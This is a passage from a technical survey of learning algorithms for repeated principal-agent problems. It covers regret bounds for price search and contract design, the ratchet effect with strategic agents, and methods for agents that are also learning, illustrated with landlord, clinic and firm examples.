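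The greedy rule nearly matched the best plan when there were few rounds, but did significantly worse as the number of rounds grew. Diagnose-and-act did badly in short relationships, which could end before it had found all the prices, and improved in longer ones. The sequential approximation was indistinguishable from the best plan at every length, although the proof guarantees only that it costs at most 7 more. With five alternatives and three payment levels, it was slightly worse than the best plan but still well ahead of the two simple rules. It also needed far less computing time than the best plan as the number of alternatives or payment levels grew.

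Greedy rules can fail even with unlimited time. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a seller who faces a series of customers and knows that one of two demand curves applies, but not which. They note that companies commonly set prices by variants of the greedy rule. In one of their examples, the probability of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. Both formulas give 0.5 at a price of 1, so a sale or refusal at that price doesn't help the seller tell which curve applies.

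A greedy seller who gives the second curve a probability of 2/3 will charge 1, learn nothing, and so keep charging 1 forever. This earns 0.5 per customer, while the best price would earn 0.544 under the first curve and 0.533 under the second. Harrison and colleagues showed that a seller who avoids uninformative prices finds the right curve quickly. They also showed that two modified versions of the greedy rule lose only a limited total amount, however many customers arrive.

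### When the right payment may be none

Reddi and Brunskill's simulations compare ways of searching for a price, but they give no evidence on whether a principal should start searching, because their model assumes that even the largest payment is profitable. In the simulation with three alternatives, a principal who had learned nothing could offer 1 for the cheapest alternative in every round, and the agent would always accept. This would cut the principal's spending by a third, from 2 to 4/3 a round.

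To see what changes without this assumption, suppose the higher of the two possible prices in the first example is 14 instead of 6. Paying 14 to save 10 would lose money, so after a refusal the principal should make no more offers and accept the default. The refused trial has then cost it nothing, because it would have borne the default cost anyway. Offering 2 lowers the expected cost from 10H to

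1/4 · 2H + 3/4 · 10H = 8H

and is worthwhile even for a single round. In the original example, the refused trial was expensive only because the principal gave up a round of a profitable deal that it was sure to get.

The recursion needs only one more option, to stop making offers and bear the default cost for the remaining h rounds, for a total of h · C. A principal with one alternative should then never offer more than C − c, the amount it saves when the agent accepts. If the agent refuses an offer of C − c, its price is too high for any deal.

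The result changes again if making an offer costs money. Suppose the landlord has to spend 30 on drawing up the terms and installing a device to check the temperature. The trial gives the landlord a 1/4 chance of saving 8 a round, or 2 a round on average, so the landlord needs more than 15 rounds to recover the 30. The landlord pays the 30 whether or not the agent accepts, so a principal that thinks acceptance is unlikely may be right not to make an offer.

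The sequential method also needs a small change. The principal must currently find the exact price of one alternative before moving to the next, but if that price exceeds the saving, finding it requires offers that lose money. The principal should instead give up on an alternative once the agent has refused the largest payment that would still be profitable.

### Prices that move

A principal that has found an agent's price may have to search for it again, since a tenant who accepted 4 in October may want 6 in January. Reddi and Brunskill consider a price that can move up or down by a fixed number of levels, at most L times. The problem still reduces to a finite-state MDP, but the number of states grows as K^(2(L + 1)), where K is the number of payment levels. With ten levels, the number of states is on the order of 100 for a fixed price, 10,000 for a price that can move once and a million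 for one that can move twice.

Research on how to price goods provides simpler methods for a price that keeps moving. Suppose a change in the agent's behaviour saves the principal 10, and the agent's price is 5. A principal that pays 6 keeps 4 when it could have kept 5, like a seller who charges 4 for something the buyer would have bought for 5. Being slightly too generous costs either of them little, but a principal that offers slightly too little, or a seller who charges slightly too much, loses the whole deal for that round.

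In *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (2021), Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues studied a buyer whose valuation changes by at most ε from one round to the next, with all amounts scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a principal, the range of possible prices therefore widens by ε at each end every round. The principal pays the top of the range until it becomes too wide, then makes a few trial offers to narrow it again.

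The principal should search again when the overpayments since the last search roughly equal the loss from a new one. After m rounds the range has widened by on the order of mε, so total overpayments are on the order of m²ε. A new search loses about 1 in refused offers. The two losses are equal when m is about 1/√ε, which makes the average loss about √ε a round. If ε is 0.0001, the principal should search about every 100 rounds and will lose about 0.01 a round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

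If the changes are random, with no tendency up or down, many of them cancel out, so after m rounds the price has typically moved by only about ε√m. The principal can then wait about 460 rounds between searches and lose about 0.002 a round. Paes Leme and colleagues proved that no method can improve on these rates by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

A principal that doesn't know ε can start with a very small guess and double it whenever the agent's answer contradicts it. If the agent refuses the supposedly safe payment, its price has risen faster than the guess allows. But if the price has fallen, the agent keeps accepting and the principal keeps overpaying without noticing, so the principal also has to make a low offer in a few randomly chosen rounds, expecting the agent to refuse.

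In *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments*, Feng and Rezaeimoghadam (2026) limit only the price's total movement, V, over all T rounds, so the price may rise slowly or jump once. Their method starts a new search at regular intervals and whenever the agent refuses the supposedly safe payment. Without the regular searches, the principal could overpay forever after the price fell. Searching after refusals is also necessary because even a tiny rise in the price could otherwise make the principal lose every round until the next regular search.

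The principal also pays slightly more than the top of the range, so that small rises don't cause refusals. If this margin is √(V/T), the agent refuses only if its price has moved by more than the margin, so the limit on total movement also limits the number of refusals. With 10,000 rounds and a V of 1, the margin is 0.01 and the principal searches at least every 100 rounds. The total loss is of the order of √(TV), or 100, apart from a logarithmic factor. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam show that no method without random choices can guarantee a loss of a smaller order.

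They extend the method to a stream of customers whose valuations depend on visible characteristics, with hidden weights that drift. Offers to very similar customers can then give the seller a precise but wrong estimate for a different kind of customer, because the seller mistakes a small drift in the weights for a large difference between characteristics. The seller therefore keeps several estimates, each allowing for a different amount of drift, and makes more trial offers if any of them is still too uncertain.

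The offers may also cause the drift. *Combinatorial Bandits for Incentivizing Agents with Dynamic Preferences* (Fiez, Sekar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two agents and two incentives, where the principal decides which agent gets which. The better assignment earns almost 2 a round once the agents have got used to it. The worse one earns less and leaves both agents in a state where the better assignment at first earns nothing. A standard bandit algorithm tries the better assignment only briefly each time, gets no reward and settles on the worse one.

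Fiez and colleagues solve this by keeping each assignment for many rounds, so that the agents' preferences have time to settle, and judging it by its average reward. They tested the method in simulations based on data from Hubway, a Boston bike-sharing service that could use discounts or free rides to get customers to leave bikes where they are needed. Similarly, if a tenant needs a month to get used to a cooler flat, a landlord who offers a payment for only one week will overestimate the long-run price.

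## 2014 to 2026: what the principal loses while learning what to pay

In Reddi and Brunskill's model, the principal knows what each of the agent's actions costs the principal and has to learn only the prices. A landlord may not know the costs either, because a single heating bill depends on the weather as well as the thermostat. A landlord who doesn't know them has to pay for an action, perhaps many times, to find out what it is worth.

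Theorists measure the principal's regret against a static benchmark, which is what the principal would earn per round by repeating the best single contract with an agent that responds optimally. Most of the research assumes that the agent knows its own rewards and is myopic.

### When the principal can see the action

In *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards*, Dogan, Shen and Aswani study a principal who posts a payment for every action at once. One example is a clinic that pays a patient each week for taking statins, which lower cholesterol. The clinic can count the pills but doesn't know how much the patient dislikes taking them.

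The principal learns from the patient's choices. If a patient takes nearly all the pills for 3 when taking half would have earned 1, an extra payment of 2 is enough to make up for the difference, so the patient minds it by at most 2. The principal sometimes offers random payments to collect more bounds like this. Otherwise it picks a set of rewards that satisfies all the bounds, works out the best action to buy, and offers the estimated price plus a safety margin.

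Dogan and colleagues give a regret bound of order √(T log T) for T rounds. Its constants can grow exponentially with the number of actions, because a random offer is sure to test a comparison between two actions only if the payments for all the others happen to be low. The bound is also hard to reconcile with the method's schedule. At the lowest setting, the principal makes only about 50 random offers in a million rounds. Its safety margin shrinks only as those offers accumulate, so it would keep overpaying noticeably.

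Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*, have the principal learn the prices first, one action at a time. Their algorithm, IPA, assumes that the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every price does too. For K actions and T rounds, it works as follows:

1. Offer 1/2 for an action. After an acceptance, try the middle of the lower half of the range, and after a refusal, the middle of the upper half. Continue halving the range for log₂ T rounds.
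2. Do the same for each of the other actions.
3. Add 1/T to the top of each final range, so that the agent strictly prefers the action at that payment.
4. In the remaining rounds, run a standard bandit algorithm in which each option's reward is the principal's reward from the action minus this payment.

With ten actions and a million rounds, the principal needs 20 offers to find each action's price to within a millionth, so the whole search takes 200 rounds. If the principal's own rewards also lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most about 400 during the search. Afterwards it overpays by at most two millionths a round, or 2 in total.

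Since the agent now accepts every offer, the principal faces an ordinary bandit problem. Suppose it adds an allowance for uncertainty to each action's average reward, as in the earlier example of product ratings. After n tries the allowance is about √(log T / n), ignoring constants. An action that is worse than the best by Δ therefore drops out after about log T / Δ² tries, which cost the principal log T / Δ. Actions that are worse by less than Δ may never drop out, but together they can't cost more than TΔ. The regret is therefore at most about

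K · log T / Δ + T · Δ

The two terms are equal when Δ is √(K log T / T), and each is then √(KT log T).

In the example, this is about 11,750. It arises when the actions differ by only about 0.012, so ruling one out takes about 100,000 tries. The principal therefore loses far more from not knowing its own rewards than from not knowing the agent's. The difference between these losses shrinks when the actions are easy to tell apart. If nine actions were each worse than the best by 0.5, the principal would lose only about 250 while ruling them out, which is similar to what it loses while finding the prices.

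IPA's rate can be improved only a little, because even a principal who knew every price would face the bandit problem. A million rounds allow 100,000 tries of each action, which leaves a random error on the order of √(K/T), or 0.0032, in each action's average. If one action is better than the rest by that amount, the principal can't reliably identify it and may lose 0.0032 a round, or about 3,200 in total. IPA's rate exceeds this lower limit, √(KT), only by a factor of √(log T), which is 3.7 here.

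These rates are less impressive over a human lifetime. Dogan and colleagues simulate a patient who receives weekly payments for 2,100 weeks, from age 40 to 80, and chooses among four levels of adherence. IPA would take 48 weeks to find the prices, and √(KT log T) would be about 250, or 0.12 a week.

### Cheaper searches and changing options

A principal loses more from a refusal than from a slightly generous offer, so it can find the agent's price at a lower total loss by reducing its offer in small steps than by binary search. Suppose the price lies in a range of width w. The principal starts at the top and lowers its offer in steps of w² until the agent refuses. The agent accepts at most 1/w offers, each too generous by at most w, so the overpayments add up to at most about 1. The principal loses at most about 1 more from the refusal, which narrows the range to width w².

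Repeating this takes the width from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256, 1/65,536 and then less than a billionth. Five repetitions, at a cost of about 2 each, are enough for a million rounds or even a billion. *Contextual Search in Principal-Agent Games* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding rate as log log T and traces this kind of search to work by Kleinberg and Leighton in 2003. The search would barely help IPA, whose main cost has a different source, but it matters to a principal who already knows its own rewards.

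The search can become much harder if the options change from round to round. Feng and colleagues consider a principal who offers the agent a share of the reward. The principal can see the features that determine each action's cost to the agent, but doesn't know how much each feature matters. With only three actions and two features, regret over T rounds can be at least of order T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million rounds. The agent may prefer one action to an unfamiliar one at almost every share, in which case the agent's choice reveals little about the unfamiliar action's cost.

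A principal who can pay for a named action avoids this problem, because a large enough payment will always get the agent to take that action. Scheid and colleagues extend IPA to changing options with d features and random rewards for the principal. Their regret bound is of order d√T · log T, which is close to the best possible even for a principal who knew the prices.

### When the principal sees only results

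In *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) credit Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan with introducing the problem of learning a contract when effort is hidden. The 2014 work by Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan concerned crowdsourcing platforms, which can pay for the quality of finished work but can't see how hard anyone tried. In this setting, the principal learns about the agent's action only through its results.

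Linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward, are the simplest to learn. In the three-action example from Dütting and colleagues, the actions bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average and cost the agent 0, 1 and 2. The agent does nothing if its share is below 1/4, takes the middle action if its share is at least 1/4 but below 1/2, and takes the most costly action if its share is 1/2 or more.

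| Agent's share | Principal's profit |
|---|---|
| Just under 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 3 |
| Just under 1/2 | about 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 |

No linear contract earns more than 3, although the best contract of any kind earns 3.5. The jumps make learning difficult, because a principal who has tested a share of 0.49 thousands of times still doesn't know what would happen at 0.5. But a larger share never leads the agent to an action with a lower average reward, so the principal loses little by offering slightly more than necessary.

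The principal can use this to limit its search to a grid of shares spaced ε apart. If its rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most ε a round, or Tε over T rounds, by rounding the best share up to the grid. Choosing among the 1/ε shares is a bandit problem with regret of about √(T/ε). The two losses are equal when ε is T^(−1/3), which makes the total regret of order T^(2/3). With a million rounds, the principal tests about 100 shares and has regret on the order of 10,000.

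A finer search would not help in the worst case. A profitable jump might raise profit by 0.01 in just one of 100 narrow intervals. Detecting a difference that small takes about 10,000 tries, so checking every interval would use up all million rounds. Poiani and colleagues report that Zhu and colleagues established this T^(2/3) rate, up to logarithmic factors, in 2023. They also cite a method with regret of order √(ndT) for an agent with n actions and d possible types, when n is small compared with T. With fewer actions and types, there are fewer places where profit can jump. If the principal could see its expected profit after each round instead of one random result, the regret rate for linear contracts would fall to log log T.

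### The cost of more detailed contracts

A general contract sets a separate payment for each outcome, so the principal has more to learn. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) proves that with m outcomes, the best possible worst-case regret over T rounds is of order T^(m/(m+1)), apart from logarithmic factors. The result holds for any number of actions and for a stream of different agents drawn from a fixed population.

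| Outcomes, including failure | Rate | Over a million rounds | Rounds needed for an average loss of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | T^(3/4) | 32,000 | 100 million |
| 5 | T^(5/6) | 100,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | T^(10/11) | 285,000 | 10²² |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The first row has the same rate as linear contracts because, when the only outcomes are success and failure, the best contract pays only for success and is therefore linear.

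The upper bound depends on finding a scale on which profit has no jumps. If all amounts in the one-round example are divided by ten, success is worth 1, effort costs 0.1 and the agent works for a bonus of at least 0.5. Profit jumps from 0.2 to 0.3 at that bonus. The sum of the bonus and the probability of success is 0.9 just below the jump and 1.1 at it, so the two contracts are no longer close together when measured by this sum. A higher bonus never makes success less likely, so two contracts with nearly the same sum must have similar bonuses and success rates, and therefore similar profits.

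The principal doesn't know the success rates, but it can set a target for the sum of the bonus and the observed success rate. It raises the bonus when the sum is below the target and lowers it when the sum is above it. Ai and colleagues run one such routine for each target on a grid and use a bandit algorithm to choose among the routines.

Adding the same amount to every payment does not change the agent's choice, so with m outcomes the choice depends only on the m − 1 differences between payments. A grid over these differences with spacing ε has about ε^(−(m−1)) points. The principal loses Tε by restricting itself to the grid and about √(T · ε^(−(m−1))) while learning which point to use. Balancing these two losses gives ε = T^(−1/(m+1)) and the regret in the table.

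The lower bound comes from hiding a small improvement in one of about ε^(−(m−1)) separate regions. Each region takes about 1/ε² tries to check, so the principal needs about ε^(−(m+1)) rounds to check them all. If T is no larger than this, the principal can miss the improvement and lose about ε per round.

Exponents from different papers are easy to compare wrongly because the papers may count outcomes differently. Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, quote a lower bound on regret of T^(1 − 1/(m+2)) from Zhu and colleagues. This appears to exceed the regret that Ai and colleagues achieve, which is T^(1 − 1/(m+1)). The two match if m in Zhu and colleagues' formula excludes the outcome worth nothing to the principal, as it does in their proof. Ai and colleagues also found that this proof fails when there are more than two outcomes in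 total, because it treats the agent's losses from different outcomes separately even though they add up. They replace it with a new proof.

Poiani and colleagues give the older lower bound as T^(1 − 1/(2m+1)), which has the same exponent as Zhu and colleagues' upper bound. With three or more outcomes, this lower bound would contradict Ai and colleagues' result under either way of counting. For two outcomes, Zhu and colleagues' upper bound is T^(4/5), or about 63,000 over a million rounds. The new method reduces that figure to 10,000.

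A platform that replaces pass and fail with five quality grades might therefore write a better contract, but it could need a million times as many rounds to find it. Ai and colleagues do not estimate how much the finer grades are worth, which depends on the application. Their lower bound describes the worst case, and a principal who knows more about the agent can learn faster.

Poiani and colleagues show how much the principal's loss depends on whether the agent's cost of effort stays the same. Their agent either works or shirks, and the principal knows how likely each outcome is in either case but not how costly the agent finds effort. If each round brings a different agent, in any order, the lowest achievable loss over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), however many outcomes there are. If the agent's cost stays the same, the loss grows as √T (1,000 for a million rounds), apart from logarithmic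 factors.

The number of outcomes stops mattering because the agent's decision depends only on the difference between the expected pay for working and for shirking. The principal can calculate the cheapest contract that produces any given difference, so it only has to learn how large the difference must be. When the agent's cost is fixed, the principal can find this out with a slower version of binary search. In the project, it could keep the same bonus for 100 rounds and see whether the number of successes is closer to 60 or to 40.

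This search takes longer when effort has little effect on results, but effort is then also worth less. If effort raises the chance of success by δ, and success is worth 1, the principal needs about 1/δ² rounds to tell whether the agent is working. If it tests only bonuses that could be profitable, it loses at most about δ in each round, so it loses about 1/δ over the whole search. If δ is below 1/√T, the principal can ignore effort and lose no more than √T.

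### Refusing now to be paid more later

A farsighted agent can exploit these methods. It could refuse IPA's low offers during the 200 rounds of price search, then collect an inflated price in the other 999,800.

The earlier trial offer of 2 shows how costly this can be. In that example, the default costs the principal 10 a round, and the agent's price is 2 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 6. An agent whose price is 2 gains nothing by accepting, because the payment only covers its loss. If it refuses once, it collects 6 in every later round and gains 4 each time, for a total of 44 over twelve rounds.

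Both types of agent therefore refuse, and the principal learns nothing. It expected the trial to reduce its total cost from 72 to 63, but the cost rises to 76. Economists call this the ratchet effect. An agent that reveals it would accept less gets worse terms from then on, so it hides the fact. Reddi and Brunskill's two-round case of a dishonest agent works the same way. Their reduction to a small MDP therefore fails with a strategic agent, because its answers no longer narrow the range of possible prices.

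The principal could try to get an honest answer by offering 46 in the first round and 2 afterwards, which would give the cheaper agent the same gain of 44. But an agent with a price of 6 would also take the 46 and then refuse every later offer.

If the agent values all rounds equally, no other scheme does better than paying 6 in every round. The principal has to pay 6 to get the expensive agent to cooperate in any round, and the cheap agent can get the same payment by imitating the expensive one. Each such round saves the principal 4 with probability 3/4 and costs it an extra 4 with probability 1/4. This is a net saving of 2 on average, so the principal should buy cooperation in every round rather than try to learn the agent's price.

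An agent can also pretend to have different preferences from the start. Dogan and colleagues give an example with three actions, worth 0, 4 and 3 to the agent and 1, 8 and 2 to the principal. Both prefer the second action, so no payment is needed. Suppose the agent behaves as if the third action were worth 9.5. The principal then pays the agent 5.5 to take the second. This leaves the principal with 2.5, which is more than the 2 it would get from the third. The agent's payoff rises from 4 to 9.5.

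To do this, the agent needs to know the principal's rewards, and it loses 1 in each round it takes the third action to keep up the pretence. The principal cannot detect the deception, because every choice fits the false preferences. A method such as IPA could even appear to succeed, with almost no regret against a benchmark calculated from those preferences.

### Waiting before using an answer

The ratchet effect is weaker when the agent cares less about later rounds than the principal does. The principal can then collect an answer now and commit to not acting on it until much later.

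Suppose it opens with an offer of 3, then pays 6 for each of the next 32 rounds whatever the answer was. From round 34 onwards, it pays 3 if the agent accepted the opening offer and 6 if it refused. For an agent with a price of 2 and a γ of 0.9, refusing loses 1 immediately. The extra 3 a round from round 34 is worth at most

3 · 0.9³³ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 0.93

so the agent accepts. If the delay were one round shorter, the extra money could be worth 1.03 and the agent might refuse. A principal that values all rounds equally prefers this scheme to paying 6 throughout if the relationship lasts more than 36 rounds.

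*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) builds a general learning method on this idea. In each round, the agent has a private type, reports a type that may be false, and takes a hidden action. The principal announces in advance how it will respond to each report. The agent knows the principal's whole algorithm. The principal does not know either side's rewards at the start.

If the principal ignores a round's results for the next ℓ rounds, and rewards are between −B and B, the agent can gain at most 2Bγ^ℓ / (1 − γ) by deviating from its best choice in the current round. With B equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.9, a delay of 100 rounds reduces this limit to 0.0005. If γ is 0.99, reaching the same limit takes a delay of almost 1,300 rounds. During the delay, the principal can repeat its last announcement or use a neutral one that treats all reports alike.

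The principal then learns the agent's preferences from its reports. It offers a choice between slightly different responses, sees which one the agent's report selects, and narrows the possibilities by a form of binary search. Next it runs a bandit algorithm, restricted to announcements under which honesty is the agent's best choice by a small margin. Wu and colleagues prove that the principal's regret, measured against what it would earn from a myopic agent, is of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

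This loss grows more slowly than T^(m/(m+1)), partly because reports carry information that results alone do not. The bound contains a constant that depends on the problem and may be large. The proof requires bounded rewards and a finite number of types, each with some chance of appearing. No two types can have identical or exactly opposite preferences.

Even the logarithmic factors are large in practice. The method sets aside about (log n)⁶ rounds for learning the agent's preferences, where n is the number of times it later updates its announcement. With a million rounds, the schedule has 5,712 updates, each followed by 81 rounds of waiting, which leaves more than half of the rounds for learning the preferences.

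Delay also makes the agent only approximately myopic, and when pay depends on results, a tiny departure from the agent's best action can cost the principal a lot. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show how to limit the loss. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the agent may take any action within δ of its best, the principal can still earn a profit at most 2√δ − δ below its usual best. To do this, the principal moves each payment part of the way towards its own reward from that outcome, which gives the agent a larger stake in good results. For a δ of 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.02 a round.

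If the relationship has no fixed end and the agent values all future rounds equally, no delay is long enough to stop it from accepting an early loss for a later gain. In the example, it would give up 1 in the first round to get an extra 3 in every round after the delay.

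## Since 2023: when principal and agent are both learning

Most of the methods so far assume that the agent knows how much it likes each action. A tenant in a new flat doesn't know this yet. Suppose the tenant has spent ten evenings at the warm setting, worth 8 on average, and only one at the cooler setting, a windy night worth 2. The tenant's price for the cooler setting is then 6. If the landlord pays for a second cool evening and it turns out to be worth 6, the cooler setting's average rises to 4, and the price falls to 4. A third cool evening worth 7 would bring the price down to 3. If the landlord never pays, the tenant has no reason to try the cooler setting again, and the price stays at 6.

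For an agent that judges actions by its own past rewards, the price of action a is therefore

t(a) now = [the agent's highest current average] − [its current average for a]

and every payment can change later prices, because it affects what the agent tries. In the 2011 model of changing preferences, experience could change the agent's values in any way. Here each action has a fixed true average reward, so the agent's estimates settle down if it tries each action often enough. The principal sees the agent's choices but not its rewards or its averages.

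### An agent that is usually right

Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, took a first step from the fully informed agent of their earlier work to one that is still learning. They assume that after an initial period, the probability that the agent fails to choose its truly best option in round t, payments included, is at most

k · √(log 2t / t)

With k equal to 1, this is about 3 per cent in round 10,000 and 0.4 per cent in round 1,000,000. With k equal to 10, the formula gives more than 1 until about round 730, so it gives no information about the agent's earlier choices. The principal has to wait because it can't learn much from an agent that doesn't yet know its own preferences.

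Any single choice by the agent might be a mistake, even in later rounds. For each possible set of agent rewards, the principal therefore adds up how much the agent would have lost through its past choices if those were its true rewards. It then adopts the set with the smallest total. As in the earlier method, the principal makes random offers in some rounds and offers an estimated price plus a safety margin in the others.

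The principal's regret over T rounds grows slightly faster than T^(11/12), which is close to linear. The exponent comes from the difficulty of telling the agent's mistakes from the principal's own. Ignoring logarithms, the agent's mistakes add up to about √T. A random offer exposes an error of size β in the principal's estimate with probability about β², and by an amount of about β, so each offer provides about β³ of evidence on average. The method makes up to about T^(3/4) random offers. Their combined evidence outweighs the agent's mistakes only if β³ · T^(3/4) is larger than √T, so errors smaller than T^(−1/12) can go unnoticed. Adding a safety margin of that size in every round adds about T^(11/12) to the total regret.

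For a million rounds, this is 316,000, ignoring constants. Reducing the average loss to 0.01 a round would take 10²⁴ rounds.

Dogan and colleagues simulated a utility that pays a company to reserve battery capacity, for example in its customers' electric cars. Each hour, the company chose among five or ten levels of capacity, for up to 40,000 hours (about four and a half years). The utility's estimates and payments moved towards the correct values, and its average loss fell. But with their settings, the utility would still be making random offers about a fifth of the time at the end.

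### Coase's theorem with two learners

Scheid and colleagues allow the agent to use any learning algorithm that meets a condition on its regret. They ask whether two parties who are both learning can still reach the bargain that Coase described.

Suppose the upstream firm in the earlier example can produce either 10 units, which earns it 50, or 6 units, which earns it 42. After subtracting the harm, the joint surplus is 10 at the higher output and 18 at the lower. Without payments, each round at 6 units costs the upstream firm 8. If its regret over 10,000 rounds is 800, it produced 6 units in at most 100 of them. The two firms together lose 8 in each of the other rounds, which adds up to at least 79,200. The theorem that joint losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds rests on this argument. The faster the upstream firm learns what is good for itself, the closer the joint loss comes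 to the maximum of 80,000.

With payments, the joint loss is at most the sum of the two firms' regrets. The upstream firm can earn at least 50 a round by choosing its favourite output, so its benchmark is 50. The downstream firm's benchmark is the largest possible joint surplus, 18, minus that 50. The result is −32, made up of 24 in harm at 6 units and a payment of 8. The two benchmarks therefore add up to the largest joint surplus, and the payments cancel out when the firms' earnings are added together. If the regrets are 800 and 3,000, the joint loss is at most 3,800. So if both firms' average regrets go to zero, the average joint loss does too, even though each firm cares only about itself.

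It remains to show that the downstream firm can achieve this. Scheid and colleagues' algorithm for it, BELGIC, adapts IPA's binary search to an agent that may give the wrong answer:

1. Offer a payment in the middle of the range of possible prices for one action, and keep it fixed for a batch of T^α rounds.
2. Count how often the agent takes the action. If it nearly always does, lower the top of the range to just above the payment. If it nearly never does, raise the bottom to just below the payment. If the answers are mixed, the payment is already close to the price, so stop.
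3. Repeat until the range has a width of about T^(−β), then do the same for the other actions.
4. Add a safety margin to each estimated price, then run a bandit algorithm in the remaining rounds, as in IPA.

The batches work because mistakes cost the agent money. If an offer exceeds the price by 0.03, the agent loses 0.03 each time it refuses, so an agent with low regret can't refuse often. Scheid and colleagues assume that in any block of t rounds with fixed payments, the agent's regret is at most C · t^κ with high probability. The principal has to know upper limits on C and κ. For the search to succeed in a long relationship, β/α must be less than 1 − κ.

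For the standard bandit algorithm described earlier, adapted to account for payments, κ is 1/2. Scheid and colleagues then set α to 3/4 and β to 1/4, and the principal's regret grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million rounds, each batch lasts about 31,600 rounds, and the search finds each price to within about 1/32.

If the law instead gives the downstream firm control of the upstream firm's output, the upstream firm pays for permission to produce more. Scheid and colleagues argue that the upstream firm can run the same search, so the joint surplus approaches its maximum whichever firm holds the right.

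One simulation involved two firms and ten possible outputs over five million rounds. The fifth output was best for the upstream firm, and the eighth was best for the pair. When both firms ran a standard bandit algorithm without payments, the upstream firm settled on the fifth output. When the downstream firm used BELGIC, the upstream firm moved to the eighth. The published results show how often the upstream firm chose each output, but not how much the downstream firm paid or whether it recovered the cost of the search.

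The theorem guarantees very little at this scale. With ten actions and the value of C that Scheid and colleagues prove for the standard algorithm, their condition for a reliable search holds only beyond about 10²² rounds. A full search with α = 3/4 and β = 1/4 would also take 6.3 million rounds, which is longer than the whole simulation. The simulated search presumably used shorter batches or stopped early.

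### Why the principal learns no faster than the agent

If the agent's regret grows as T^κ, the principal's regret under BELGIC grows as T^((κ+1)/2), so the principal's exponent is halfway between the agent's exponent and 1. For example, the principal's exponent is 3/4 when the agent's is 1/2, and 0.9 when the agent's is 0.8.

Suppose the principal knows only that the agent's regret over 10,000 rounds will be at most 100. The agent could then lose 0.01 by mistake in every round. It might refuse every offer that is 0.01 above its price, or accept every offer that is 0.01 below it. The principal can't find the price more precisely than that, however it interprets the answers. More rounds improve the estimate only as fast as the agent's average regret falls. The principal also has to pay enough above its estimate to keep an agent that makes such mistakes from switching to another action.

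A principal that knows more about how the agent chooses can do better. For example, an agent that always chooses by the average rewards it has seen so far refuses only offers that are too low given those averages. Its answers therefore reveal its current price exactly, even if the averages are far from the true values.

### An agent that follows its averages

Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, study an agent that never experiments. In each round it takes the action with the highest sum of payment and average past reward. They argue that this describes online shoppers better than a sophisticated bandit algorithm does.

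BELGIC's assumption rules out agents like the one in Liu and Ratliff's example, which chooses between two actions that each pay either 1 or nothing. The first pays 1 with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.9, but the agent starts with an estimate of zero for both. The principal pays it to try the first, and it happens to receive 1. The principal then offers a tiny payment for the second action in every round. The agent's average for the first action may fall, but it never reaches zero, so it always exceeds the payment. The agent therefore never tries the second action and loses about 0.8 a round for the rest of the game.

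Liu and Ratliff also question the earlier assumption that the agent chooses its truly best option, apart from rare mistakes. Dogan and colleagues showed that an agent using a simple learning rule can satisfy this assumption, but their proof also requires the principal to use their algorithm, with suitable settings on both sides, and neither party can normally impose an algorithm on the other.

Liu and Ratliff's own method narrows down the set of actions worth paying for. It works in phases, each about four times as long as the last, and keeps one list of promising actions and another of rejected ones. In each phase, the principal does the following:

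1. Pay the agent to take each rejected action a moderate number of times.
2. Search for the current price of each promising action.
3. Add a margin for later changes in the price, and pay the agent to take each promising action many times.
4. Test whether each promising action is still worth keeping.

The search in step 2 takes at most 40 rounds per action when T is a million. It is a binary search, except that whenever the agent refuses an offer, the principal immediately repeats the lowest offer the agent has accepted. If the agent refuses that too, the price has moved out of the search range, so the principal stops searching and allows for the change.

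In step 4, the principal wants to find the action with the highest joint surplus but can see only its own averages. It offers 1 plus its own average for every promising action, so that the agent's choice depends on the sum of both parties' averages. Suppose the agent's averages for two actions are 0.6 and 0.3, and the principal's are 0.2 and 0.7. The principal offers 1.2 and 1.7, which makes the actions worth 1.8 and 2.0 to the agent. To test the first action, the principal adds a small bonus, say 0.1, to the offer for that action. The agent still chooses the second, so the principal rejects the first. The extra 1 in each offer keeps the agent from choosing an action the principal has already rejected.

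### Why the principal has to pay for bad actions

Most bandit algorithms that reject actions never return to them. Here, that would make prices unstable, because each price depends on the agent's current favourite, which may be an action the principal has rejected. When the agent refuses an offer, it takes its favourite instead, and the reward changes that action's average.

If the agent has tried its favourite action only four times, with an average reward of 0.5, a reward of 1 on the next try raises that average to 0.6 and the price of every other action by 0.1. After 1,000 tries, the same reward would raise the average by only 0.0005. The principal therefore pays for rejected actions until their averages are stable enough for its searches to work.

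Suppose there are equal numbers of promising and rejected actions, and the principal wants about 10,000 rounds of each promising one. The method then pays for roughly 100 rounds of each rejected action, at a cost on the order of 100. This limits the search error to about 0.01, which costs another 100 over 10,000 rounds. Paying for either fewer or more rounds of the rejected actions would increase the total cost.

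With K actions, the principal's regret over T rounds is of order √(KT log(KT)). This is only a logarithmic factor above the earlier lower bound of √(KT), so the agent's learning hardly changes the rate. But the method doesn't reduce regret as much as it could on easy problems, because it keeps paying for actions already known to be bad.

### When the agent also experiments

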